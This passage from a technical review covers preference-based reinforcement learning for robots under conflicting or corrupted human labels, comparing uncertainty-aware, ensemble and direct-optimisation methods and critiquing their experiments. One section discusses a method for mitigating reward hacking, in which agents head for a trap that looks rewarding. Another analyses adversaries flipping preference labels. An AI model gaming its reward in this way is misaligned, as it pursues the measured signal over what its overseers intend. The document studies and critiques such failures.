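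$$a_t = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\max(b_t - \theta_\xi(s_t,a),\,0)\big], \qquad b_{t+1} = \frac{b_t - r_t}{\gamma}.$$

After each step, the threshold falls by the reward received. The division by $\gamma$ restates what remains in terms of the new time step.

Suppose the threshold starts at 6 and there is no discounting. Later the robot can take a certain reward of 3, or a gamble that returns 8 nine times in ten and −5 once:

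| Reward so far | Threshold left | Shortfall, certain reward | Shortfall, gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.7 | Certain reward |
| 12 | −6 | 0 | 0 | Either |
| −10 | 16 | 13 | 9.3 | Gamble |

The last row shows that a careful robot may not remain careful after a bad start. The episode is by then already among the worst outcomes, and the objective maximises the average within that group. This could be dangerous if a robot that has dropped one cup can still break the table. Iterated CVaR instead applies the average over the worst outcomes again at every step. Ni and Lai say others have combined it with human feedback.

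The result also depends on the starting threshold, which UA-PbRL sets to the tenth percentile of the current policy's return. In the first example, a policy that always takes the short route has a tenth percentile of −20, and neither route falls below that, so training does not change the policy. A policy that takes each route half the time has an average tenth percentile of −7. The short route then has an expected shortfall of 1.3 and the long route none, so training moves the policy towards the long route. Ni and Lai avoid this problem by searching over starting thresholds.

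### Wrong labels count for more in the worst tenth

CVaR can amplify mistakes in the labels. If a wrong label raises the estimated return of the short route's bad outcome from −20 to −10, the route's average rises by 1, but its worst-tenth average rises by 10. In general, an error in the worst outcomes can change CVaR by up to $1/p$ times as much as it changes the average.

Ni and Lai prove an upper limit on the total return a learner loses compared with the best policy. When an adversary can flip up to $C$ labels, the main part of the limit due to ordinary label noise grows as $1/\sqrt{p}$, and the part due to flips grows as $C/p$. At $p = 0.1$, these parts are about 3 and 10 times as large as for the ordinary average, though the actual loss could be smaller than the limit.

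Their method gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly covered features, because a flipped label does the most damage there. It sets each weight before the label arrives. In simulations with four kinds of attack, this weighting consistently reduced the total loss compared with an unweighted version. The theory assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that someone can state a maximum number of flips. UA-PbRL has no comparable protection, although a single wrong label matters most in the rarely compared segments it relies on for caution.

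### Results on simulated robots

Xu and colleagues tested the full method on Risky Ant, in which a four-legged robot walks to a target, and Risky Swimmer, in which a three-segment robot swims to one. In both tasks, random noise disturbs the robot's movements in a marked region between the start and the target. The reward at each step is a small bonus for speed minus the distance to the target. For each robot, the team recorded 100 trajectories from a policy trained for average return and 100 from a cautious policy, then had a program label 5,000 pairs of trajectory segments.

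They evaluated every method on 100 episodes with each of four random seeds. A violation is a time step spent inside the marked region.

| Method | Ant, mean reward | Ant, worst-tenth reward | Ant, violations | Swimmer, worst-tenth reward | Swimmer, violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PbRL | −1815 | −3092 | 58.4 | −4513 | 332.9 |
| Risk-neutral distributional PbRL | −1583 | −2922 | 68.5 | −4316 | 316.7 |
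| Reward ensemble with CVaR | −1677 | −2592 | 51.2 | −3792 | 220.1 |
| UA-PbRL, uniform prior | −2061 | −2577 | 44.4 | −3856 | 252.4 |
| UA-PbRL, risk-neutral objective | −1768 | −2635 | 53.2 | −4070 | 230.8 |
| UA-PbRL | −1896 | −2215 | 21.8 | −3498 | 113.6 |

UA-PbRL had the highest reward in the worst tenth of episodes and the fewest violations on both tasks, but it earned less in ordinary episodes. On Ant, it scored about 707 points per episode more than the distributional baseline in the ten worst episodes and about 427 less in the other ninety. On Swimmer, its mean reward of −2913 was the lowest of any method.

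Both ablations increased violations. On Ant, replacing the learned prior with a uniform one doubled them to 44.4, and using a risk-neutral objective raised them to 53.2, so the full method's advantage depends on both the learned prior and the risk-averse objective. The uniform prior also lowered the mean reward on Ant, so the learned prior did more there than make the policy more cautious.

Xu and colleagues also varied $p$ on Ant. Violations rose steadily from 19.1 at $p = 0.05$ to 53.2 at $p = 1$, but mean reward did not change as consistently. It was lower at 0.2 (−1993) than at 0.1, although 0.2 should allow more risk. They chose 0.1 for the other experiments partly because of these results, so this value may suit Ant especially well.

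The maze results are less certain. In three versions of PointMaze, a ball rolls to a target by a short route through a noisy region or by a longer, calm one. These are the results for UA-PbRL and the best other method on each measure, with standard deviations:

| Maze | Worst-tenth reward, UA-PbRL | Best other method | Violations, UA-PbRL | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −16.6 ± 58.9 | −30.3 ± 44.6 | 86.1 ± 86.4 | 172.3 ± 19.7 |
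| 2 | 53.1 ± 10.5 | 48.3 ± 8.0 | 5.2 ± 7.3 | 98.0 ± 16.1 |
| 3 | 48.9 ± 55.1 | 41.8 ± 16.7 | 27.7 ± 33.1 | 53.7 ± 47.0 |

If these standard deviations measure variation across the four seeds, the 14-point reward advantage in the first maze has a standard error of about 37 points. Only the drop in violations in the second maze is beyond doubt.

### What the marked region tests

A program produced the labels in all of these tests, so none of the inconsistency came from people disagreeing. In the mazes, the program preferred the risky route 60% of the time. On Ant and Swimmer, it preferred the segment with the higher reward if the difference exceeded 10, and otherwise the one with more steps in the marked region. The labels therefore favoured the region when the rewards were close, but UA-PbRL still avoided it. Counting each visit as a violation makes sense if the region is dangerous, but a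 person who gave these labels might object to the detour.

The noisy transitions left segments from the region with fewer comparisons, which made the reward there uncertain. The same noise made the outcome of crossing the region unpredictable, so a CVaR policy might avoid it even when trained with the exact reward. Xu and colleagues didn't test a CVaR policy with the exact reward, so their results can't show how much of the caution came from the reward distribution. An experiment with a calm region that has few labels and a noisy region that has many could separate the two effects.

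Real disagreement would probably have a weaker effect. If a hundred people split evenly over a movement and the prior is uniform, the standard deviation of its reward is 0.20. If the distribution is roughly normal, the average of the worst tenth is only 0.35 below the mean, so training would do little to discourage the movement.

### Human labels with added penalties

Xu and colleagues also used the public Uni-RLHF labels for four sets of recordings from two simulated robots, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". To create risk, they added random penalties to the reward. At each step, the cheetah had a 10% chance of losing 70 points if it was running above a set speed, and the walker had a 10% chance of losing 30 points if it was leaning too far.

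| Recordings | Mean reward, UA-PbRL | Ensemble with CVaR | Worst-tenth reward, UA-PbRL | Ensemble with CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, replay | 679 | 518 | 659 | 407 |
| Walker, expert mix | 1153 | 919 | 932 | 601 |
| Cheetah, replay | 384 | 260 | 177 | 96 |
| Cheetah, expert mix | 551 | 536 | 184 | 152 |

The replay sets come from a partly trained policy's past experience, and the other two mix expert and weaker behaviour. UA-PbRL had the highest worst-tenth reward on all four sets, though the difference on the last set is small compared with the spread of about 50 for both methods. Standard PbRL had a slightly higher mean on that set, at 553.

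These results are better evidence that the method can learn from human answers, but the risk still didn't come from disagreement. The people who labelled the clips presumably knew nothing about the penalties. According to Xu and colleagues, UA-PbRL did well because fast running and steep leaning were rare in the recordings and so had uncertain rewards. These were also the penalised behaviours, and the penalties averaged 7 points per step for speeding and 3 for leaning, so maximising the mean reward would also have favoured caution. If the rare behaviour had been an unusually good gait, the same caution would have steered the policy away from it.

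They also used two language models to compare UA-PbRL with distributional preference learning, which represents disagreement. GPT-4o judged answers to 280 prompts, many designed to draw out harmful replies. On the larger model, answers from UA-PbRL beat those from the original model 65.7% of the time, compared with 62.9% for distributional preference learning. Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance.

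### Disagreement among reward models

An easier way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. In *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) train three models on the same labels, with different starting weights and batches of data. The models should make similar predictions where labels are plentiful, but their predictions spread out where labels are scarce because the starting weights have more influence there.

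Suppose three reward models score one grasp 5, 5 and 5, and another 9, 6 and 3. The second grasp has the higher mean, 6, but its standard deviation is 3. A rule that subtracts the standard deviation from the mean gives the first grasp 5 and the second 3, so it picks the first. This doesn't require a Beta prior or any change to the training loss.

Xu and colleagues object that there is little explanation of why disagreement among models should match uncertainty in human preferences. Disagreement among models plausibly reflects uncertainty when labels are scarce, but not when the labels themselves conflict. If a thousand labels for the same pair split six to four, every model should learn a reward gap of about 0.41, and the models would disagree very little. The models can also share a mistake, since they all learn from the same wrong labels.

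In the robot tests, an ensemble with the CVaR objective did worse than UA-PbRL but often came closest to it. It had the second-best worst-tenth reward on three of the four sets of human labels. A team that already trains several reward models could therefore try the CVaR objective before building a Beta network.

### Discounting rewards when annotators differ

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, uses disagreement between annotators directly. The method, UARD, scores an action by

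$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\,\sigma_m + \beta\,\sigma_h)},$$

where $\mu$ is the average value from five critics, $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation among them, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation among the rewards that three annotators assign. With the published settings, the denominator is $1+\sigma_m+\sigma_h$. An action with a value of 4, $\sigma_m = 0.5$ and $\sigma_h = 1$ scores 1.6, so the agent would prefer a certain value of 2.

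The formula works only when values are positive. If the same action had a value of −4, its score would be −1.6, so uncertainty would make the action look better. Every return on Risky Ant was negative. Rewards learned from comparisons also have no natural zero, so UARD's choices would depend on where the zero was set. A penalty that subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

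In a small grid world with a trap that looked rewarding, the full method cut trap visits from 16.2 to about zero. Discounting by critic disagreement alone left 4 visits, and discounting by annotator disagreement alone left 9. Measuring both kinds of disagreement without discounting left 13.5 visits, so the uncertainty estimates helped much more when the agent acted on them.

In the largest grid, UARD made 93.6% fewer trap visits than a standard learner, but it also seems to have missed the goal. Its 274 trap visits over 100 episodes would add about 11 points per episode, and 80 steps would subtract about 8. The remaining 3 points already exceed its reported average reward of 1.2, even without the 10 points for reaching the goal.

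Singha also reports that the gap between observed and true return in the small grid fell by 95.9%, to 3.2. But the average returns are 9.1 and −4.0, a gap of 13.1, which would mean a fall of about 83%.

The annotators were programs, and one of them was five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement was higher at the traps by design. Real people would also disagree about some movements because their tastes differ, and UARD would discount those movements for everyone. The annotators gave numerical rewards rather than preference labels, so using the formula with comparisons would first require estimating how much people's rewards vary.

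### Using uncertainty to decide what to try

Liang and colleagues use their three reward models for the opposite purpose. Their method, RUNE, adds the standard deviation to the mean reward:

$$r_{\text{total}} = \hat r_{\text{mean}} + \beta_t\,\hat r_{\text{std}}, \qquad \beta_t = \beta_0(1-\rho)^t.$$

With $\beta_t = 1$, the second grasp in the earlier example scores 9 instead of 3. The robot tries it, labellers compare the result with other attempts, and the reward models' predictions should then differ less. The bonus weight shrinks during training, so the policy gradually returns to maximising the mean.

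The 2022 tests used a scripted teacher that made no errors. On Sweep Into with 10,000 labels, RUNE raised PEBBLE's success rate from 80% to 100%. On Door Unlock with 2,500 labels, the success rate rose from 64% to 80%, but results varied so much across the five runs that this gain could easily be due to chance.

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, extend the idea to planning. Their system learns to predict how the robot and its surroundings will move, imagines many possible action sequences and scores each one by

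$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\big(\mu^r_t+\lambda_r\sigma^r_t+\lambda_d\sigma^d_t\big)+\gamma^H\big(\mu^q_H+\lambda_q\sigma^q_H\big).$$

The superscripts $r$, $d$ and $q$ stand for the reward, the predicted movement and the value beyond the planning horizon $H$. Each $\mu$ is an average and each $\sigma$ an uncertainty. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. Once it can no longer request labels, it switches to a learned policy with no uncertainty bonus.

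Over ten MetaWorld tasks, UBP2's success rate, averaged over the whole of training, was 76.1%. A version without any of the uncertainty bonuses or the new way of choosing pairs reached 62.6%, and RUNE reached 60.8%. The ablations show that uncertainty about the reward played a smaller part in planning than the name of the method suggests:

| Part removed | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 76.1% |
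| Reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| Value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Movement uncertainty | 69.8% |
| Optimistic choice of pairs to label | 69.3% |

Reward uncertainty did help determine the choice of pairs, which favours segments with high but uncertain predicted rewards. These labels also came from a program that knew the true reward. The kind of uncertainty matters more when human labels conflict. A bonus for disagreement between people would keep sending the robot back to the same disputed movements, because more labels wouldn't remove the disagreement. Nabail and colleagues estimate reward uncertainty with a measure designed to exclude randomness in the answers. This should help, but they didn't test it with people.

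### When to be careful and when to explore

Whether to avoid uncertain rewards depends mainly on whether anyone can label what the robot tries next. Suppose the true reward of a new grasp is equally likely to be 9, 6 or 3, and a familiar grasp is certainly worth 5. If new labels can reveal the true reward, the robot can use the new grasp when it is worth 9 or 6 and return to the familiar one when it is worth 3. It then averages about 6.7 per use, compared with 5 if it never tries the new grasp. Over 100 later uses, the difference is about 167 points, which could justify collecting a fair number of labels.

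When training uses a fixed set of recordings, no new labels arrive, so a bonus for uncertainty would steer the robot towards the movements with the most uncertain rewards without ever reducing that uncertainty. Avoiding uncertain rewards makes more sense there, and also once a robot is working near people, where a bad outcome does more harm than a failed trial in a simulator. During online training, however, a robot that avoids a movement collects no new labels on it and may underestimate that movement's reward indefinitely.

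A project can explore in simulation while labels are available, then train the final policy with a CVaR objective. UBP2 does the first part, but its final policy maximises average value with no penalty for uncertainty. Xu and colleagues suggest the reverse order, in which UA-PbRL learns from recordings first and then improves through interaction. On a real arm, either order needs limits on speed and force that don't depend on the learned reward, because exploration favours movements whose reward is uncertain.

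## Training a policy directly from conflicting labels

A policy already ranks actions, because it makes some more probable than others. Direct methods train these probabilities to match the preference labels without first fitting a reward model. Wrong or conflicting labels therefore affect the robot's behaviour directly, so the loss that trains the policy has to account for them.

### Direct preference optimisation

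Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) for language models in 2023. Vatsa, Xie and Jin (2026), in *RoDiF*, adapt the derivation to robots. It starts from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually one that imitates recordings, and looks for a policy $\pi$ that earns a high reward $r$ without moving far from it:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[r(s,a)] - \eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

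The solution is $\pi(a|s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)\,e^{r(s,a)/\eta}/Z(s)$, where $Z(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives the reward that a policy implies:

$$r(s,a) = \eta\log\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + \eta\log Z(s).$$

The last term is the same for any two actions in the same state, so it cancels in the reward gap:

$$\Delta = \eta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A|s)} - \log\frac{\pi(B|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B|s)}\right].$$

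The DPO loss is the usual $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$ for a label that prefers $A$. Minimising it changes the policy's probabilities directly.

If labels split six to four, the best gap is still 0.41, but its effect on the robot depends on $\eta$. If the reference policy chooses $A$ and $B$ equally often, the trained policy chooses $A$ 60% of the time with $\eta = 1$ and 98% of the time with $\eta = 0.1$. Three unanimous labels for $A$ still push the probability of $B$ towards zero whatever the value of $\eta$, so the penalty for leaving the reference policy doesn't prevent this.

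### Regret and contrastive preference learning

DPO compares two actions in one state, but labellers usually compare clips that pass through different states. In *Contrastive Preference Learning*, Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) handle whole clips by assuming that people judge them by regret, which is how far a clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. Unlike summed reward, regret accounts for how well placed the robot is at the end of a clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* found that assuming regret also led to better-aligned policies than assuming summed reward.

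The advantage of an action, $A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, compares the value of taking that action and then behaving optimally with the value of behaving optimally from the start. Adding up the advantages over a clip gives its regret with the sign reversed. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which also rewards a policy for varying its actions, the best policy satisfies $A^*(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi^*(a|s)$. Hejna and colleagues can therefore replace the unknown advantages with the policy's own log-probabilities. Without the discount on later steps, the model is

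$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{t\in A}\log\pi(a_t|s_t) - \alpha\sum_{t\in B}\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big).$$

Contrastive preference learning (CPL) fits this formula to the labels by ordinary supervised learning. DPO is the special case in which both clips have one step and start in the same state. With unlimited labels, CPL recovers the best policy, but the proof assumes that every label is based on the same expert's reward.

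With limited labels, many policies fit equally well, including some that mostly choose actions missing from the recordings. For example, if the log-probabilities of the winning and losing clips are −10 and −12 and $\alpha = 1$, the loss is 0.13. If both fall by 20, the loss is the same, although the policy is far less likely to produce either clip. CPL therefore multiplies the losing clip's log-probability by a number below 1. With a multiplier of 0.5, the loss is 4 in the first case and 14 in the second, so training favours policies that keep the recorded actions probable.

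Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six MetaWorld tasks, with labels computed from a fully trained policy's estimates of regret. When each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better on five of the six tasks than P-IQL, which learns a reward and then runs offline reinforcement learning. When the policies were trained on camera images with the same kind of labels, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours and P-IQL in 16.5.

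Hejna and colleagues compared CPL with P-IQL on four locomotion data sets with 100 or 500 human labels each, and the results were mixed. CPL scored 109 and P-IQL 89 on one set of hopping data, but CPL scored 48 and P-IQL 72 on one set of walking data. The researchers first trained a model to predict preferences between whole segments and used it to label many more pairs, which could have spread any errors in the original labels. The labels on the walking data came from one person who followed planned rules, so they provide little evidence about labels from a crowd.

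Labels can also conflict because different policies produced the clips. Suppose a clumsy policy takes a short route and spills the coffee, while a skilled one takes the same route and arrives early. People may prefer the long route in the clumsy policy's clips and the short one in the skilled policy's. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, point out that CPL treats all clips as if the best policy had produced them, so it would mistake this difference for randomness in the environment. Their method records which policy produced each clip and corrects the score for how far that policy departs from the best one. Storing this information adds little overhead. But a labeller who sees only a few seconds may not know what the robot would have done next, so it is unclear how much of this correction applies to human labels.

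### Why diffusion policies need an approximation

Many robot policies output a normal distribution over actions, whose probabilities come from a simple formula. Such a policy works poorly when a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, because the average of the two routes goes through the obstacle. A diffusion policy can represent both routes. It starts with random numbers and removes noise in several steps to produce an action. Countless sequences of intermediate values can lead to the same action, so its probability is an integral over all of them, which has no closed form. DPO and CPL need that probability, so *Aligning Diffusion Behaviors with Q-functions for Efficient Continuous Control* (2024) concludes that neither method can be applied to diffusion policies without modification.

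Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, use the network's denoising error instead. They add a known amount of noise to a recorded action, ask the network to predict the noise, and measure the squared error $E$. A small error means that the policy is likely to produce the action. With $E^+$ for the preferred segment and $E^-$ for the other, the loss is

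$$-\log\sigma\big(-\rho\,(E^+ - E^-)\big) + \mu\,E_{\text{data}},$$

where $E_{\text{data}}$ is the average error over all recordings. With $\rho = 10$ and errors of 0.8 and 1.0, the estimated probability of the label is 88%.

Shan and colleagues make two approximations in the first term. They replace the policy's own denoising sequences with sequences made by adding noise, which are easier to sample. They then use one random noise level at a time, which gives an upper bound on the original loss. *DPDP* (2026), which also trains on such a bound, notes that the bound and the original loss are guaranteed to have the same minimum only under idealised conditions.

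The second term comes from the forward KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi)$, and keeps the policy imitating the recordings. Without it, errors of 0.8 and 1.0 could rise to 2.0 and 3.0. The gap between them would widen, as the labels require, while the policy got worse at producing either movement. DPO's usual penalty is the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the diffusion loss it becomes a fixed offset that doesn't depend on the policy being trained, so it can't stop both errors from rising. The change in success rate or return during preference training shows the difference:

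| Task | Forward KL | Reverse KL | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door Open | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Drawer Open | +47% | +7% | −74% |
| Button Press | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker, replay data | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper, replay data | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| Half-cheetah, replay data | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Shan and colleagues' method beat CPL on four of six locomotion data sets according to their reported scores, though they say it was five. It beat P-IQL on three of the six and lost on the rest. A program produced all the labels, and these experiments didn't include conflicting ones. Imitating the recordings should limit how far a wrong label can move the policy, but it would also limit the effect of correct labels that favour rare behaviour.

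### Diff-UAPA carries a prior from group to group

Miao, Xu and colleagues extend the Beta prior to diffusion policies in *Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment for Diffusion Policies*. Their method, Diff-UAPA, adapts a policy to one group of users after another. It assumes that people's preferences reflect regret, and trains the policy on a maximum a posteriori (MAP) objective. The objective includes an informative Beta prior, which is meant to reduce the influence of inconsistent preferences between groups. The abstract reports robust results on simulated and real robots but gives no formulas or figures, so the details could not be checked.

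The formula below is a reconstruction that combines UA-PbRL's objective with a regret-based score, and the published one may differ. Let a trajectory's score be $g(\tau) = \alpha\sum_t \log\big[\pi(a_t|s_t)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|s_t)\big]$. The policy would then maximise

$$\sum\log\sigma\big(g(\tau^+)-g(\tau^-)\big) + \sum_\tau\big[a_\tau\log\sigma(g(\tau)) + b_\tau\log\sigma(-g(\tau))\big].$$

The first sum fits the labels. The second adds $a_\tau$ fictitious wins and $b_\tau$ fictitious losses against a trajectory with a score of zero. A diffusion policy would also need to approximate the log-probabilities, for example with denoising errors.

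The score depends heavily on how much of the earlier groups' evidence the prior keeps. Suppose a first group prefers a fast gait to an average one in 54 of 60 comparisons, and a second group prefers it in only 4 of 40. Starting from $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ and keeping all the earlier votes gives a compromise score of $\log(59/43)$, about 0.32, the same as if both groups had answered at once. If the prior keeps only a tenth of its earlier count, the score mostly reflects whichever group answered last. Here it falls to −1.35, which trains the policy away from the fast gait.

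### RoDiF treats each label as a constraint

RoDiF avoids the approximation by treating the denoising steps and the robot's movements as one decision process. In this process, an "action" is the whole sequence of denoising steps that leads to a movement. Each step is a draw from a normal distribution, so its probability has a simple formula, and multiplying the $K$ probabilities gives that of the whole sequence. The reward gap becomes

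$$\Delta = \eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(a_A^{k-1}|a_A^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_A^{k-1}|a_A^k,s)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(a_B^{k-1}|a_B^k,s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(a_B^{k-1}|a_B^k,s)}\right],$$

where $a^k$ is the partly denoised action with $k$ steps left and $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters. This requires the saved denoising sequence for each movement, which human demonstrations don't have.

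People label whole trajectories, so Vatsa and colleagues make the strong assumption that each step of the winner is probably better than the step at the same time in the loser. If a robot loses because it bumps the table at step 80, their method also treats the 79 earlier steps as probably worse. The two robots are also usually in different states by then, so the $\log Z(s)$ terms no longer cancel exactly.

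Each label then becomes a constraint on the policy's parameters, $\Delta \geq 0$. RoDiF applies conservative cutting to these constraints and keeps any policy that satisfies at least a share $1-\gamma$ of the labels. To train by gradient descent, it replaces the yes-or-no test with a soft vote, $\sigma(\Delta_i)$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(\Delta_i) - (1-\gamma)N\Big),$$

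apart from a scaling factor close to 1. Here $N$ counts the labelled steps. The effect on suspect labels shows in the gradient, the strength with which one label pushes the gap:

| Policy's probability for the reported answer | Push, ordinary DPO | Push, RoDiF |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

Under DPO, a label has the most effect on the policy when the policy most strongly contradicts it. Li, Yang and colleagues (*$\alpha$-DPO*) argue from a different analysis that DPO losses for image generation are inherently sensitive to wrong labels and individual differences. Under RoDiF, a strongly contradicted label has almost no effect. RoDiF also multiplies every label's effect by a common factor that falls towards zero once the votes exceed their target. Training starts from the reference policy, which gives every label a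 probability of 50%, so all labels have equal effect at first and the majority determines which way the policy changes.

### Results with up to 30% corrupted labels

Vatsa and colleagues tested RoDiF on five simulated manipulation tasks that a robot can complete in more than one way, such as passing obstacles on the left or right. The aim was to make a pretrained policy use the preferred way more often. These are the percentages of trials in which it did:

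| Task | Before training | No wrong labels | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding obstacles | 20 | 88 | 86 | 84 |
| Pushing blocks | 20 | 68 | 75 | 66 |
| Sorting blocks | 23 | 38 | 34 | 33 |
| Aligning a box | 82 | 90 | 89 | 86 |
| Stacking blocks | 26 | 52 | 43 | 41 |

Wrong labels did little damage on most tasks, although the policy often failed to follow the preference in sorting and stacking even when every label was correct. Task success changed little. With 30% of labels wrong, it rose from 78% to 84% on obstacle avoidance and fell from 58% to 54% on pushing.

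Three other preference methods, CPO, IPO and SimPO, did worse than RoDiF in a comparison whose RoDiF figures match those for the obstacle task. With 30% wrong labels, they used the preferred route in 71%, 58% and 21% of trials respectively. But they were at least 19 points behind RoDiF even with no wrong labels, and CPO scored 2 points higher with 30% wrong labels than with none. The comparison therefore shows that RoDiF worked better overall, but not that it was more robust than CPO. Comparing RoDiF with a version that uses the ordinary DPO loss is a better test of robustness, because the two performed about equally well on correct labels. The DPO version's performance fell more as errors increased.

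Two features of the experiments made the problem easier. First, Vatsa and colleagues set $\gamma$ according to the known error rate on obstacle avoidance and pushing, though they used 0.45 on the other three tasks. Second, they made labels by pairing every preferred trajectory with every rejected one, then reversing a random share of the labels. The obstacle task had 20 of each, so every trajectory appeared in 20 pairs, and about 19 in 20 trajectories still have mostly correct labels after 30% are flipped. By contrast, a person who misses a collision would probably mislabel most of that trajectory's pairs.

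### How the two methods treat a split vote

Suppose several people label the same pair and the policy can set its gap freely. The table gives the best gap under the ordinary loss, with one fictitious vote added on each side, and under RoDiF's soft votes:

| Labels for $A$ and $B$ | Ordinary loss | With $\mathrm{Beta}(1,1)$ | Conservative cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–0 | Infinite | 1.39 | Infinite |
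| 6–4 | 0.41 | 0.34 | Infinite |
| 60–40 | 0.41 | 0.40 | Infinite |
| 5–5 | 0 | 0 | Any gap fits equally well |

The prior reduces the gradient on the policy, and it matters most when there are few labels. The cut discards the minority labels. With six labels against four, the soft votes sum to $4 + 2\sigma(\Delta)$, which keeps rising as the gap $\Delta$ grows. The tolerance $\gamma$ affects how soon training slows down, but not its direction. Under the ordinary loss, the opposing gradient from the four labels increases as the gap grows, which stops the gap at 0.41. RoDiF removes this opposing gradient, which is useful if the four labels are mistakes but harmful if they reflect real preferences.

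A Beta prior requires initial counts of wins and losses, or a model that estimates them. Diff-UAPA presumably also requires a decision about how much to carry over between groups. A cut requires an upper limit, $\gamma$, on the share of wrong labels. Repeated questions can help set either the prior or the limit. In Vatsa and colleagues' tests with 20% wrong labels, $\gamma$ worked best when it matched or slightly exceeded the true rate, and 0.8 was too cautious.

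When the conflict reflects real differences between groups, the cut fails more severely. Training cannot distinguish a 40% minority from a 40% error rate, so it would remove the minority's preferred movement as far as it could. When Vatsa and colleagues reversed more than half of the labels, the policy switched to the other movement, so the choice of movement depends only on which group supplied more labels. The prior at least keeps the gap at 0.40. With $\eta = 1$, a diffusion policy could then use the fast gait 60% of the time and the smooth one 40%, but each group would often get the gait it dislikes. With $\eta = 0.1$, which Vatsa and colleagues used on two tasks, even this gap would produce the fast gait 98% of the time.

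Neither method gives the policy information about which user it is serving. *Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (2025) is better suited to cases where that matters. It pretrains a diffusion model on recordings without rewards, then uses a small set of labels to find a short list of numbers that represents one user's preferences and steers the movements the model generates.

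### Direct training or a separate reward model

Direct training has fewer stages in which errors can accumulate, because it omits the separate reinforcement learning stage, where a policy can learn movements that the reward model overrates. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) adds that this stage is computationally difficult. A direct method can still favour actions absent from the recorded data, as the results without a penalty show.

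The main drawback is the lack of a reward distribution to inspect or optimise cautiously. DPO's implied reward is a single number for each action, and it can be the same whether it is based on three votes or three hundred. It also omits $\log Z(s)$, so rewards from different states can't be added up into the returns that a CVaR objective needs. Training several policies and comparing their implied reward gaps wouldn't reveal conflict either. For a pair with many split labels, the gaps would be nearly equal across policies, as they would be across several reward models.

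People can also test a separate reward model before the robot moves. They can check it against pairs with an obvious answer, replace a bad one without retraining the policy from scratch, and use it to score new attempts. *FDPP* (2025) learns a reward model from human labels, then uses it to improve a pretrained diffusion policy with online reinforcement learning. Some checks work for direct methods too. For instance, CPL's formula gives the policy's predicted answer for any pair, so a few clips of falls could reveal a reversed preference.

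The experiments don't show which approach works better when labels conflict, because the comparisons of P-IQL with CPL and with Shan and colleagues' method didn't vary the amount of conflict. Direct training seems a reasonable choice when a pretrained policy already performs the task safely and the labels are only used to choose among its existing behaviours, as in the RoDiF tests. If some of the movements could hurt someone and few people have compared them, learning a reward distribution is worth the extra stage.

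## Testing whether the method copes with inconsistent labels

A robot trained on conflicting labels could perform well because it has a larger network, or because its recordings produce a good policy even when some labels are wrong, rather than because of the uncertainty model. A useful test therefore controls the errors in the labels and runs the method with and without the uncertainty model. Simulated teachers make it possible to control the errors because their true reward is known.

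### B-Pref's simulated teachers

The teacher in B-Pref computes the true total rewards $S_A$ and $S_B$ of two clips and then takes four steps:

1. If $\max(S_A, S_B) < \delta_{\text{skip}}$, it skips the pair, because neither clip shows anything worth rewarding.
2. If $|S_A - S_B| < \delta_{\text{equal}}$, it calls a tie.
3. Otherwise it draws an answer with $P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(\beta(S_A - S_B)\big)$. A $\gamma$ below 1 first reweights the totals towards the end of each clip.
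4. It reverses that answer with probability $\epsilon$.

Lee and colleagues change one setting at a time, starting from an oracle that always picks the higher total:

| Teacher | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | $\beta = 1$ | Errors mostly on close pairs |
| Myopic | $\gamma = 0.9$ | The last 10 steps of a 50-step clip carry 65% of the weight |
| Mistaken | $\epsilon = 0.1$ | One answer in ten reversed, however clear the pair |
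| Skipping | $\delta_{\text{skip}} > 0$ | No label when both clips are poor |
| Tie-giving | $\delta_{\text{equal}} > 0$ | A label of 0.5 when the clips are close |

Both thresholds equal a tenth of the current policy's average reward per clip, so they rise as the robot improves. If that average is 30, the teacher calls two clips a tie when their total rewards differ by less than 3.

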